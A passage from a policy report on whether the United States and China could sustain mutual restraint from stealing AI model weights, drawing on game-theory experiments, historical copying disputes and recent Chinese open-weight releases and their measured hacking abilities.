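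All these games are prisoner's dilemmas, so even the disadvantaged player does better when both cooperate than when both defect. Open release could make China worse off under mutual restraint than under mutual theft, as in the earlier example. In the laboratory, cooperation was already scarce when incentives were much less lopsided than that.

### Linking two games

Montez and colleagues tested whether linking two games helps cooperation, as tying AI to trade might. They recruited 436 students in Lausanne, who earned 31 Swiss francs on average. Each student played two prisoner's dilemmas side by side. In both games, mutual cooperation gave each player 135 points and mutual defection gave each 60. A player who defected on a cooperator got 216 points in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. Some students played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each.

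With a 50 percent chance of another round, selfish players can sustain cooperation in the easy game but not in the hard one. Players who have the same partner in both games, and only they, can pool the threats from the two, which should make cooperation possible in both. But the students who had a single partner did not cooperate significantly more than the others.

The team ran a second experiment with 128 students, in which everyone played the hard game first and saw the result before playing the easy one. A player who defected in the hard game could now be punished in the same round, which in theory makes linkage much more powerful. The table shows how rounds ended in both experiments when the chance of continuing was 50 percent.

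| Both players cooperated in | Games played together, one partner | Games played together, two partners | Hard game first, one partner | Hard game first, two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Linking the games made both complete success and complete failure more common. In the second experiment, it raised mutual cooperation in the hard game from 31 to 44 percent of rounds, while mutual cooperation in the easy game fell from 52 to 48 percent. If AI is the hard game and trade the easy one, a government that cared mainly about AI theft might accept that trade-off. But the share of rounds with no mutual cooperation at all rose by nine percentage points, and players with a single partner earned no more on average than those with two.

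The students' reactions explain why. The online appendix to the published version, by Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, covers players who had just cooperated in both games and whose partner had cooperated in the hard one. When their partner in the easy game had defected, 51 percent of those with the same partner in both games defected in the next hard game, compared with 26 percent of those with a different partner in each. When their partner in the easy game had cooperated, 94 percent of those with the same partner kept cooperating in the hard game, compared with 82 percent of those with different partners. So the threat of retaliation in the hard game worked roughly as theory predicts, but players defected in the easy game often enough that their partners had to carry it out. In a presentation of the study, Laferrière and colleagues say it challenges the idea that linking independent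 policy issues cannot harm global cooperation.

Experiments in which students act as firms give mixed results. Montez and colleagues list several in which meeting in more than one market led firms to compete less, as Bernheim and Whinston's theory predicts. But *Testing Forbearance Experimentally* found that firms that met in several markets competed harder. Mason and Phillips studied markets that a new competitor might enter, and found evidence that entry in one market made rivals compete harder in other markets where they met. In *Collusion in horizontally connected markets*, Phillips and Mason connected two markets through a firm that operated in both, and found that competitive behaviour spread through that firm more readily than cooperative behaviour. A trade dispute could damage an understanding between governments on AI in the same way, even if neither had stolen anything.

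### From students to governments

The researchers in these experiments set the payoffs themselves and changed them while keeping the rest of the game nearly the same. The disadvantaged player's smaller reward was therefore almost certainly why cooperation fell from 70 to 32 percent. Nobody can run the same test on relations between the United States and China, so the direction of these effects is much better evidence about governments than the percentages are.

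A student who trusted the wrong partner in the laboratory lost a few cents in a round. A government that did the same could lose a military advantage, and the officials responsible would have to answer for it. It would therefore be unwise to count on governments to cooperate without a selfish reason, as 40 percent of participants did. Governments also get less practice. The Lausanne students played about 26 matches each when the chance of another round was 50 percent, so an early mistake affected only one match among many.

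The largest difference between the experiments and AI theft is probably how well each side can observe the other. Players in the Bonn and Lausanne experiments learned what their partner had done right after each round, whereas a government might learn of a theft late or blame the wrong country. The experiments therefore probably make restraint look easier than it would be. They may also understate the risk that linking games spreads the damage from a mistake. Montez and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Thomas and Willig in which players who cannot observe each other's actions well do better if they keep their games separate.

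Governments, unlike the students in Bonn, can talk to each other. In earlier experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review, players with unequal payoffs who could exchange messages often agreed on a pattern of play that gave the disadvantaged player a larger share, and they rarely broke the agreement. Washington and Beijing could negotiate a similar side payment, which would give China a reason for restraint even if it had no secrets to lose.

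## Historical cases in which one side had more to steal

In the four cases below, governments faced rivals that copied a great deal and had little worth copying in return. The cases involve company secrets, novels, recordings and software, and military electronics. Each copier eventually held back for a time or lost much of its ability to copy, but fear of being copied in return looks like a large part of the reason only in the case of the novels.

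### The Obama–Xi pledge of 2015

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the closest the United States and China had come to a no-theft understanding. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and a twice-yearly high-level dialogue on cybercrime.

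American companies had far more at stake than Chinese ones. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* cites a 2013 estimate by an American commission that intellectual property theft came to $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent. Such totals are rough at best, but Beijing complained mostly about American surveillance rather than about American companies copying Chinese products.

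The promise covered hacking but not bribing employees, and commercial theft but not spying for national security. Good Authority's *What you need to know about the cyberspying deal with China* (2015) explains that Chinese hackers could still break into an American company and take its secrets, as long as nobody passed them to Chinese companies for competitive advantage. A promise about AI in the same words would forbid stealing Anthropic's weights for a Chinese lab but allow stealing them for the Chinese army, though the break-in would look the same to Anthropic.

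When Obama and Xi Jinping announced their pledge against cyber espionage for commercial gain, Obama said that the US government did not engage in it (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). If that was true, the American half of the pledge required no change in US behavior and gave China no new protection. To retaliate in kind, the US government would have had to start stealing for American companies and decide which of several competitors got each secret.

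Not everyone accepted the American account. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* contrasts it with reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, the World Bank and other economic targets. American officials replied that they collected such information for national security and did not hand trade secrets to companies. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* points out that American policy is to collect foreign scientific and technical secrets, including companies' designs, partly to counter other countries' advances. It argues that the government would inevitably have to pass some of this intelligence to private companies, since they do most American research.

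That argument is an inference, not a documented case. Even if it is correct, the pledge did little for China, because Washington would have classed such spying as national security. There was almost no mutual deterrence in 2015, since American spies could keep taking whatever Chinese secrets they were taking even if China kept its word.

China did have to fear other kinds of punishment. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The attorney general called these the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). The charges embarrassed Beijing but could do little to officers who stayed in China.

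The threat of sanctions was more serious. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone it found responsible for major thefts of trade secrets through hacking. By the end of August the press was reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. About a week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders that the measures under preparation would put "significant strains" on relations if the dispute continued.

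Rollins and colleagues cite press reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at American request before Xi travelled. By mid-October the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the order, so Washington had its promise without the economic cost of sanctions. Freezing the assets of a few companies would have cost the American economy little, which made the threat easier to believe than the broad trade penalties in the formal models. Such narrow sanctions may also have been too weak a threat. Good Authority doubted that they would do much to Chinese companies with little business in the United States.

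### Measuring the fall in Chinese hacking

Chinese hacking did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the American security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives two monthly totals from this research. The Cipher Brief published other monthly totals, but a FireEye insider wrote the article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

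| Period | Chinese intrusions | Source | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More than 60 | The Cipher Brief | Researchers publicly identify a Chinese army hacking unit |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW | The United States indicts five officers the next month |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | The Cipher Brief | Obama signs the sanctions order in April |
| Around September 2015 | About two dozen | The Cipher Brief | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
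| May 2016 | Fewer than five | FCW | Xi has reorganised the military's hackers five months earlier |

The two sets of figures may not match exactly, because The Cipher Brief's seem to cover only American targets. FireEye's chart also counts active intrusions, so a long break-in can appear in several months. Some of the fall could therefore reflect victims removing hackers faster after the publicity of 2013. Still, it is hard to explain a drop this large by how intrusions were counted. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent decline in two years, and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its promise.

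However, roughly two-thirds of the decline came before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused that part. American pressure might have, since FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the summit.

Xi was also bringing China's hackers under control for his own reasons. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese groups were notorious for moonlighting as hackers for hire, and some attacked both American and Chinese companies. The Strategist suggests that senior leaders may not have known the full scale of the hacking, and that some of it may have been corruption by military units. Xi began a campaign against corruption soon after taking power in late 2012, and soldiers who sold stolen designs on the side would have been obvious targets.

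The campaign against corruption is a more likely cause than the military reform, which fits the dates less well. Xi moved cyber operations into a new Strategic Support Force on December 31, 2015, about 18 months after the decline began. FireEye also found the decline across the United States and 25 other countries, few of which had made threats against China. That suggests a cause inside China, but only weakly, because most of the victims were American.

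The hackers may have become harder to detect, but at least one group also seems to have changed targets. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group switched to replacements, some of which had features to avoid detection. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage and only meant to stop getting caught. But FireEye could still see Chinese groups at work elsewhere. One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States and went on breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

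The most plausible account is that Xi was already cutting back this kind of theft, and that American pressure made him do it faster and promise it in public. In the formal model, this means China's gain from theft (g) was falling and the outside penalty (s) was rising, while its potential loss from American theft (l) stayed near zero throughout.

### How the pledge broke down

The promise spread for a while. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted almost the same wording two months after the Obama-Xi summit (Burke, 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). China and the other members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, made a similar commitment in November 2016.

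The 2015 agreement did not last long. GCSB, a New Zealand intelligence agency, learned in early 2017 of a hacking campaign that it later blamed on China and judged contrary to the APEC commitment (*Cyber campaign attributed to China*). In a March 2018 memorandum, the US president accused China of supporting theft from American companies' networks and ordered action on tariffs (Federal Register, 2018). That November, Reuters reported, senior NSA official Rob Joyce said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement, but added that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made. An American intelligence assessment from July 2018, quoted in Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*, also describes Chinese activity as continuing at lower volumes than before the agreement.

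American penalties may have hastened the breakdown. FreightWaves' *USTR* reports the US Trade Representative's finding that Chinese cyber theft became more frequent and more sophisticated after March 2018, the month of the memorandum. Hacking was only one of several grievances in that document, so China could have stopped hacking and still faced tariffs. Schelling warned that a rival has little reason to comply with a threat that may be carried out anyway. But the timing is inconclusive, because New Zealand detected the campaign against it a year before the memorandum. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* also reports Joyce's statement that Chinese behaviour had worsened over the previous year, a period that began before the tariffs.

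Burke offers two other explanations. Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. The two governments had also never defined the line between commercial and national security spying, and many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, so Chinese officials could steal such a technology and tell themselves they had kept their word. Burke adds that the Trump administration made this easier by treating economic security as part of national security. A frontier AI model would be at least as hard to classify, because it can write advertisements or find weaknesses in a rival's computers.

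### American reprints and the Chace Act

Federal copyright law protected American authors from 1790, but until 1891 anyone in the United States could legally reprint a foreign book without paying for it. American publishers brought out cheap editions of Charles Dickens and other popular British writers. Britain had far more to lose from copying than the United States did, at least in the first half of the nineteenth century, because few American writers had a large audience abroad.

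*Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, by the economist Zorina Khan, uses copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a large publisher's accounts to study how this affected the American book trade. The results suggest that the United States benefited from copying, and that a country's choice of copyright law depends on how developed its economy is. Bowdoin College, where Khan teaches, similarly attributes the change of policy to Americans beginning to produce cultural works worth protecting late in the century, which shifted the "balance of the ledger".

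The American move to protect foreign authors' copyright is the most hopeful precedent for anyone who thinks China will come to respect American secrets as it acquires more of its own. But the change was slow. British publishers were reprinting Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in enormous numbers by 1852, mostly without paying her, and the United States took another 39 years to change its law. Stowe and the poet Henry Wadsworth Longfellow both lobbied for stronger copyright, and Congress had received more than 100 petitions on international copyright by 1875.

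The losses and gains from copying fell on different Americans. Authors lost royalties abroad and competed at home with British novels whose writers got nothing, while publishers saved money by reprinting. Rothchild (2024), in *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation*, identifies American publishers as the main opponents of international copyright from the 1830s onwards, during more than fifty years of failed campaigns for it. A country can therefore have a good deal to lose from foreign copying and still keep copying, if the people who gain from it have more influence than the people who lose.

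Publishers also had an informal understanding that resembled no-theft reciprocity. Under the "courtesy of the trade", the first firm to announce an American edition of a foreign book, often after paying the author for early proofs, could expect other firms not to reprint it. A firm that broke the custom could expect rivals to reprint books from its own list, so the large publishers, which all had lists to protect, mostly followed it without court enforcement.

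In the 1870s new firms began to sell foreign novels in series for ten or twenty cents a copy. They reprinted whatever sold, and the established houses could not stop them by copying back because the new firms had no courtesy titles of their own to protect. The courtesy system collapsed, and publishers who had once opposed a copyright law that bound everyone began to find it more attractive. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to a direct test of the hostage argument, since retaliation in kind worked only among firms that had something to lose.

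The Chace Act of 1891 gave foreign authors copyright on two main conditions. Their home country had to give Americans comparable rights, and their books had to be typeset in the United States, which protected American printing workers. Thirty years later the critic Brander Matthews, in an article quoted in Sunday Magazine's *Thirty Years of International Copyright*, called it the least adequate copyright law in any civilised nation. He also credited it with ending the plunder of foreign writers in the United States and of American writers abroad.

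So Americans did come to respect foreign authors' rights once they had works of their own to protect, but it took decades and required influential publishers to change sides. The same might happen in China if its leading labs began to lose more from copying than they gained. Reports that Beijing may restrict exports of its best models suggest that some officials already see those models as worth protecting. But the Chace Act was easier to enforce than a promise between spy agencies would be, because an author could find a pirated edition in a bookshop and sue the publisher in an American court.

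### Tariff threats and the WTO

By the 1990s American companies were complaining that factories in China were copying their software, films and music on a huge scale. Few Chinese programs or recordings sold in the United States, so American companies had far more to lose from copying than Chinese companies did. A threat to copy Chinese works in return would have carried little weight, so American officials threatened tariffs on Chinese exports instead. US trade law allowed them to name countries that failed to protect intellectual property and to raise tariffs on those countries' goods.

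Washington did this three times in about five years.

| Years | American threat | Chinese concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Tariffs on about $1.5 billion of Chinese goods | Joining the main copyright treaty and strengthening patent law |
| 1994–95 | 100 percent tariffs on about $1.1 billion of goods | A national campaign of raids and enforcement |
| 1996 | Tariffs on about $2 billion of goods | Closing 15 factories that made compact discs |

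China threatened tariffs of its own each time, and the two governments always settled at or close to the deadline. The United States had more leverage because it bought about $46 billion of Chinese goods in 1995 and sold China only about $12 billion. Washington used issue linkage, tying the protection of creative works, where China had almost nothing to lose, to trade, where it had a great deal to lose.

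The threats worked well at producing promises and new laws, which American officials could check by reading them, but less well at stopping copying, so Washington had to renew the threats in 1994 and 1996. Penalties aimed at a government restrain only the theft that it can control. The central government could amend a statute, but the copying went on in scattered factories, some of which had local officials as protectors or partners. Xi made a related point in 2015, when he told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every person on Chinese soil.

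The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, made this kind of bargain a general rule. Its intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires every member to give foreign owners a minimum level of protection. A member that loses a case and does not comply can face higher tariffs on unrelated goods. Many developing countries accepted TRIPS partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm products. China joined the WTO in December 2001. The United States brought a case against it over copyright and enforcement in 2007 and won on some points in 2009. China then amended its rules, and the United States imposed no retaliatory tariffs in the case.

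WTO rules also permit linkage in the opposite direction, which may matter more for AI. A country normally has to retaliate in the field where it suffered the harm. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can ask permission to retaliate in another field, such as by suspending its protection of the offender's intellectual property.

Ecuador sought to retaliate by suspending intellectual property protection in a dispute over the European Union's restrictions on banana imports, because it bought too little from Europe for tariffs to hurt. In 2000 arbitrators authorised it to suspend obligations worth $201.6 million a year, including protection for European sound recordings. Ecuador never used the permission and reached a settlement the following year. Brazil obtained a similar right in 2009 in a case about American cotton subsidies and prepared to suspend American patents and copyrights.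 In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it worked on changing the subsidies. In 2007 arbitrators allowed the small island state of Antigua and Barbuda $21 million a year of such retaliation over American restrictions on online gambling, but it did not carry out the threat and got no settlement.

In these disputes, copying was a penalty for some other offence. This penalty suits a country with little intellectual property of its own, because the other side cannot retaliate in kind. In a dispute over chips or tariffs, China could threaten to stop restraining theft from American labs, while the United States would have little leverage in threatening to copy weights that Chinese labs had already published. Open release might therefore give China an advantage in such disputes, as well as leaving it with less to lose from theft.

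The WTO limited retaliation by requiring governments to get permission first and having arbitrators cap the damage. But it would be a poor forum for disputes over AI theft. TRIPS requires governments to protect trade secrets against dishonest business practices, but no WTO ruling has applied that requirement to a government's own spying abroad. The WTO's appeals body also stopped working in December 2019, which let losing governments block rulings by filing appeals that could not be heard.

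### Soviet theft and the Farewell affair

According to Gus Weiss's *Duping the Soviets*, the Soviet Union of the 1970s was strong in pure science and rocketry but more than a decade behind the West in computers and microelectronics. In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a unit called Directorate T to obtain Western technology, with field officers known as Line X. Weiss worked on the staff of the US National Security Council and took part in the American response, so he is both well informed and an interested party.

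*Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) says that in the early 1970s the American and Soviet governments signed a code of conduct renouncing attempts to gain "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. The code had no visible effect on Line X, which used the friendlier atmosphere to get its officers into the United States. About a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

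Little restrained the Soviet Union from copying American computers. American spies wanted Soviet military secrets, but American companies had no use for Soviet computers, so a threat to steal them would not have deterred Moscow. Restrictions on legal sales may have made theft more attractive. In 1974 President Nixon barred exports of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss writes that Soviet engineers then had to design their own, and that Line X had to supply what they could not develop.

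The US government did not grasp the scale of the effort until 1981, eleven years after it began. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell by French intelligence, supplied about 4,000 pages of documents. They identified more than 200 Line X officers and showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection targets. In the formal models, a one-year delay in detection was enough to end restraint between equally matched sides.

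The West responded with expulsions and tighter control of technology, and did not rely on stealing anything back. France expelled 47 Soviet officials. According to Oleson, other countries expelled about 150 more Line X officers over the following year, and Moscow withdrew another 200 before anyone could arrest or expel them. Weiss gives a lower total of about 200 officers and sources expelled or exposed, and says that Line X collapsed in Europe. A directive that President Reagan signed in January 1983 made tighter control of technology part of American policy towards Moscow.

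Weiss also proposed a deception. The documents listed the items the KGB wanted, so the CIA could supply altered versions that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss argued that the plan would succeed even if Moscow found out, because Soviet engineers would then have to doubt everything Line X had ever brought them.

Expulsions, export controls and deception made theft harder and stolen technology less useful, but they did not give the Soviet Union a reason to keep a promise. In the formal model, such measures lower the thief's gain (g) instead of raising its loss (l). Lowering g works alone only if the reduction is large, about 78 percent in the earlier example of China after open release.

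How much the deception achieved is uncertain. Weiss reports that doctored computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The main evidence for most of this is his own word and that of other participants.

The most famous story has the weakest evidence. Thomas Reed, another former National Security Council official, wrote that sabotaged software caused a vast explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Oleson retells this at length, but his notes list serious objections. Versions of the story date the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October. The scholar Thomas Rid found no media reports from 1982 confirming it and judged the evidence too weak to count it as an established case. A former KGB official denies that it happened, and the US government has released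 nothing to confirm it. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion.

Weiss's claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design is also doubtful. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, looked very much like NASA's and completed an uncrewed orbital flight in 1988. Participants also disagree about whether the Soviets noticed the deception. Weiss says nobody ever detected it, while Reed describes a Soviet minister concluding that the West had sabotaged the technology.

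The evidence for the expulsions is stronger, since governments announced many of them at the time. They did real damage to Soviet collection, though some military intelligence officers escaped expulsion. But the Soviet Union never chose to steal less. Its theft became less productive, and then its economy failed. Weiss himself lists falling oil prices and the cost of the armed forces among the reasons for that failure.

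### What four chosen cases can prove

Chinese hacking of American companies fell even though the United States had little it could threaten to steal in return. Xi may have acted because of sanctions, corruption or a loss of interest in stolen designs, but fear of American theft was not the cause. Since restraint does not always depend on the threat of retaliation in kind, the argument that China will necessarily steal because it has published its weights is too strong.

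The four cases are weak evidence of how often such restraint occurs, and a different four might have shown much less of it. These cases are well known because somebody exposed the copying, counted it or fought it in public. A theft that nobody noticed leaves no record, and a rival that ignored every threat makes a less interesting story than one that backed down.

These cases also offer almost no comparison between equal and unequal rivals, which would help show whether a mutual hostage makes restraint stronger. The exception is the courtesy of the trade, where publishers with valuable lists showed restraint toward each other and newcomers without such lists did not. That supports the hostage argument, but publishers in one city could watch each other's catalogues far more easily than governments can watch each other's spies.

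A government's willingness to stop stealing also depends on how much it needs the technology. In 2015, China could give up stealing some industrial designs and still buy, license or develop much of what it needed. A government that expected AI to decide its military position might not give up theft for any penalty that Washington was willing to impose. Of the four copiers, only the Soviet Union may have faced stakes that high, and it did not refrain from stealing.

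Restraint that depended on threats was also brief. The 2015 pledge held reasonably well for about two years, and the Chinese promises of the 1990s needed renewing about every two years. Such a short period of restraint could justify that much diplomacy more easily in AI than in most industries, because models go out of date so quickly that two years without theft would cover several generations.

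## What Chinese developers publish and what they keep

China has less reason to respect American secrets if it has few of its own left to protect. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models. But they have kept some models closed, and even when they publish a model, they don't release most of what they used to make it.

### Which models are public

The table lists recent models from six leading Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) mainly develop AI, while Alibaba and ByteDance (best known for TikTok) are much larger technology companies.

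| Developer | Model | Launch | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Yes, 11 days later |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | Yes, 12 days later |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni | Spring 2026 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | August 3, 2026 | Promised for the following week |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | By October 2026 | Yes |
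| MiniMax | H3 (video) | July 31, 2026 | Yes, 3 days later |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 (video) | July 31, 2026 | None reported |

Moonshot had promised the K3.1 Pro weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them online a day later. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) dates MiniMax's launch of H3 to a Friday, and *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) dates its open release to the following Monday. As with K3, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing the weights during such short delays.

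Alibaba has changed course more than once. Hwang reported in the Korean outlet DigitalToday that in spring 2026 the company launched three models available only through its cloud platform and chatbot website. One was Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, audio, images and video. Alibaba had published the previous Omni model, but said the Omni series was less popular with developers. It had also kept its first trillion-parameter model closed since September 2025. Yet in August 2026 it promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model.

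Z.ai's chief executive told investors that the company no longer needed open release to win recognition abroad, and that customers who had planned to run its models themselves were switching to paid access. Z.ai still went on to publish GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 after that. ByteDance, probably the least open of the six, has published some models but has generally sold its flagship Doubao models only as a service.

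Several Chinese labs publish the weights of their strongest models. American developers, including Amazon and the leading labs, also publish weights, but not those of their best models. Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, published a model called Inkling whose design largely follows DeepSeek V3, according to 吴 (2026), in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

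### Why companies give models away

Commercial motives explain most of this openness. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that lab leaders at an AI conference in Shanghai in July said the government was not pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba had closed some of its own for business reasons. Executives might tell foreign visitors this whether or not it was true, but Alibaba's behaviour fits the explanation.

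One motive for open release is to attract users and developers. Stanford HAI found that it earns researchers credibility abroad, and that developers often benefit from the changes outsiders make to their models. Open release also presses competitors to publish. Ma Jihua, an analyst whom Zhang interviewed for the state-run Global Times, says American restrictions on advanced chips pushed Chinese companies away from closed systems that need enormous computing power. They concentrated on cheap, efficient models and released them openly so that people would build on them.

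The home market gives labs another reason to seek attention overseas. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China and that foreign customers now drive the labs' growth. Publishing a model advertises the paid version to those customers.

Publishing the weights also loses Moonshot fewer sales than it might seem to. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer to run (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most users therefore have to pay someone else to run the model, and Moonshot can compete for that business.

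A company has more reason to keep a model closed when it can sell access at a good price. Chinese consumers and businesses pay for AI video, and Hwang reports that Kling, a profitable video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, runs on a closed model. MiniMax's release of H3 is an exception to this pattern. Still, a more profitable Chinese industry would probably have more for others to steal, even if Beijing never restricted open release.

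DeepSeek has less need to make money from its models. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and say it intends to keep publishing its weights. DeepSeek could therefore keep its models open after commercial rivals had closed theirs.

### How far the best open models trail

The value of a Chinese model to an American thief depends on how it compares with the models American labs already have. Raschka's comparison is the newest and covers general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tasks in April 2026. Two other comparisons cover only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for the research group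 Epoch AI.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Leading Chinese models | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These sources used different tests on different models, so the table cannot show how quickly the gap is closing. UK AISI's results are a better guide to the trend because it had also tested open models released between January and September 2025 and found them 6 to 10 months behind. By its measure, the gap in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry's figure, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, gives no sign that the gap narrowed further.

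Developers' own comparisons tend to be more flattering than outside ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on models' performance on users' real tasks.

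### Kimi K3's hacking ability

The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack, with partial credit for partial progress. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The second test is a simulated 32-step break-in at a company with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

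| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the break-in, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026) reported the 76 percent, an average for top American models, in the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the break-in.

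The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would refuse more of this work. The simulated company also had no defenders. These conditions limit how far the results apply to real attacks, but they hardly explain a difference of 20 tasks to none. So in July 2026, American labs had a large lead in an ability that governments care about a great deal, and a spy who stole K3 would have learned little about attacking browsers.

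Tests of public weights can underestimate the abilities of a Chinese lab's private models. Before it released K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises because it did not want an open model to extend the frontier of hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the published model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version Moonshot made without these measures. American intelligence agencies would presumably like to examine the more capable version, even if American labs had something stronger.

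### What a thief gains and what an owner loses

A lag makes theft less valuable to the leader because the leader usually has other ways to get the same ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple way to calculate how much less. In its model, an actor can obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model by several routes, such as developing one, stealing one or downloading a foreign release. Each route has a fixed rate of success per year, and the actor uses whichever succeeds first. If the routes are independent, the average wait is one divided by the sum of their rates.

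Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab developing a method on its own succeeds at a rate of 2 per year, so its average wait is six months. Spying raises the rate to 4 per year, which shortens the wait by three months. An American lab with more chips and experience might have a rate of 12 per year for a comparable method, so its average wait is about a month. If spying also adds 2 per year to its rate, the wait shortens by only about four days.

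The calculation treats theft as a faster way to get something the thief could eventually produce itself. That fits general ability better than particular facts, such as what data a Chinese lab used, which an American lab's own research cannot reveal. Commey also defines a substitute by the task it has to do, and a model that can find weaknesses in software may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. An American lab that is ahead overall could therefore still want a Chinese method for something it does badly.

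The owner's loss depends on who competes with the owner and what those competitors could do with the secret. Stock prices after the launch of Kimi K3 give some idea of this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* records that shares in Z.ai fell 35.1 percent and shares in MiniMax fell 17.1 percent between July 15 and 17. Alibaba, which has many other businesses, fell just 0.7 percent. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8 and 5.0 percent. Other news also moved markets in those days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so K3 did not necessarily cause the whole difference.

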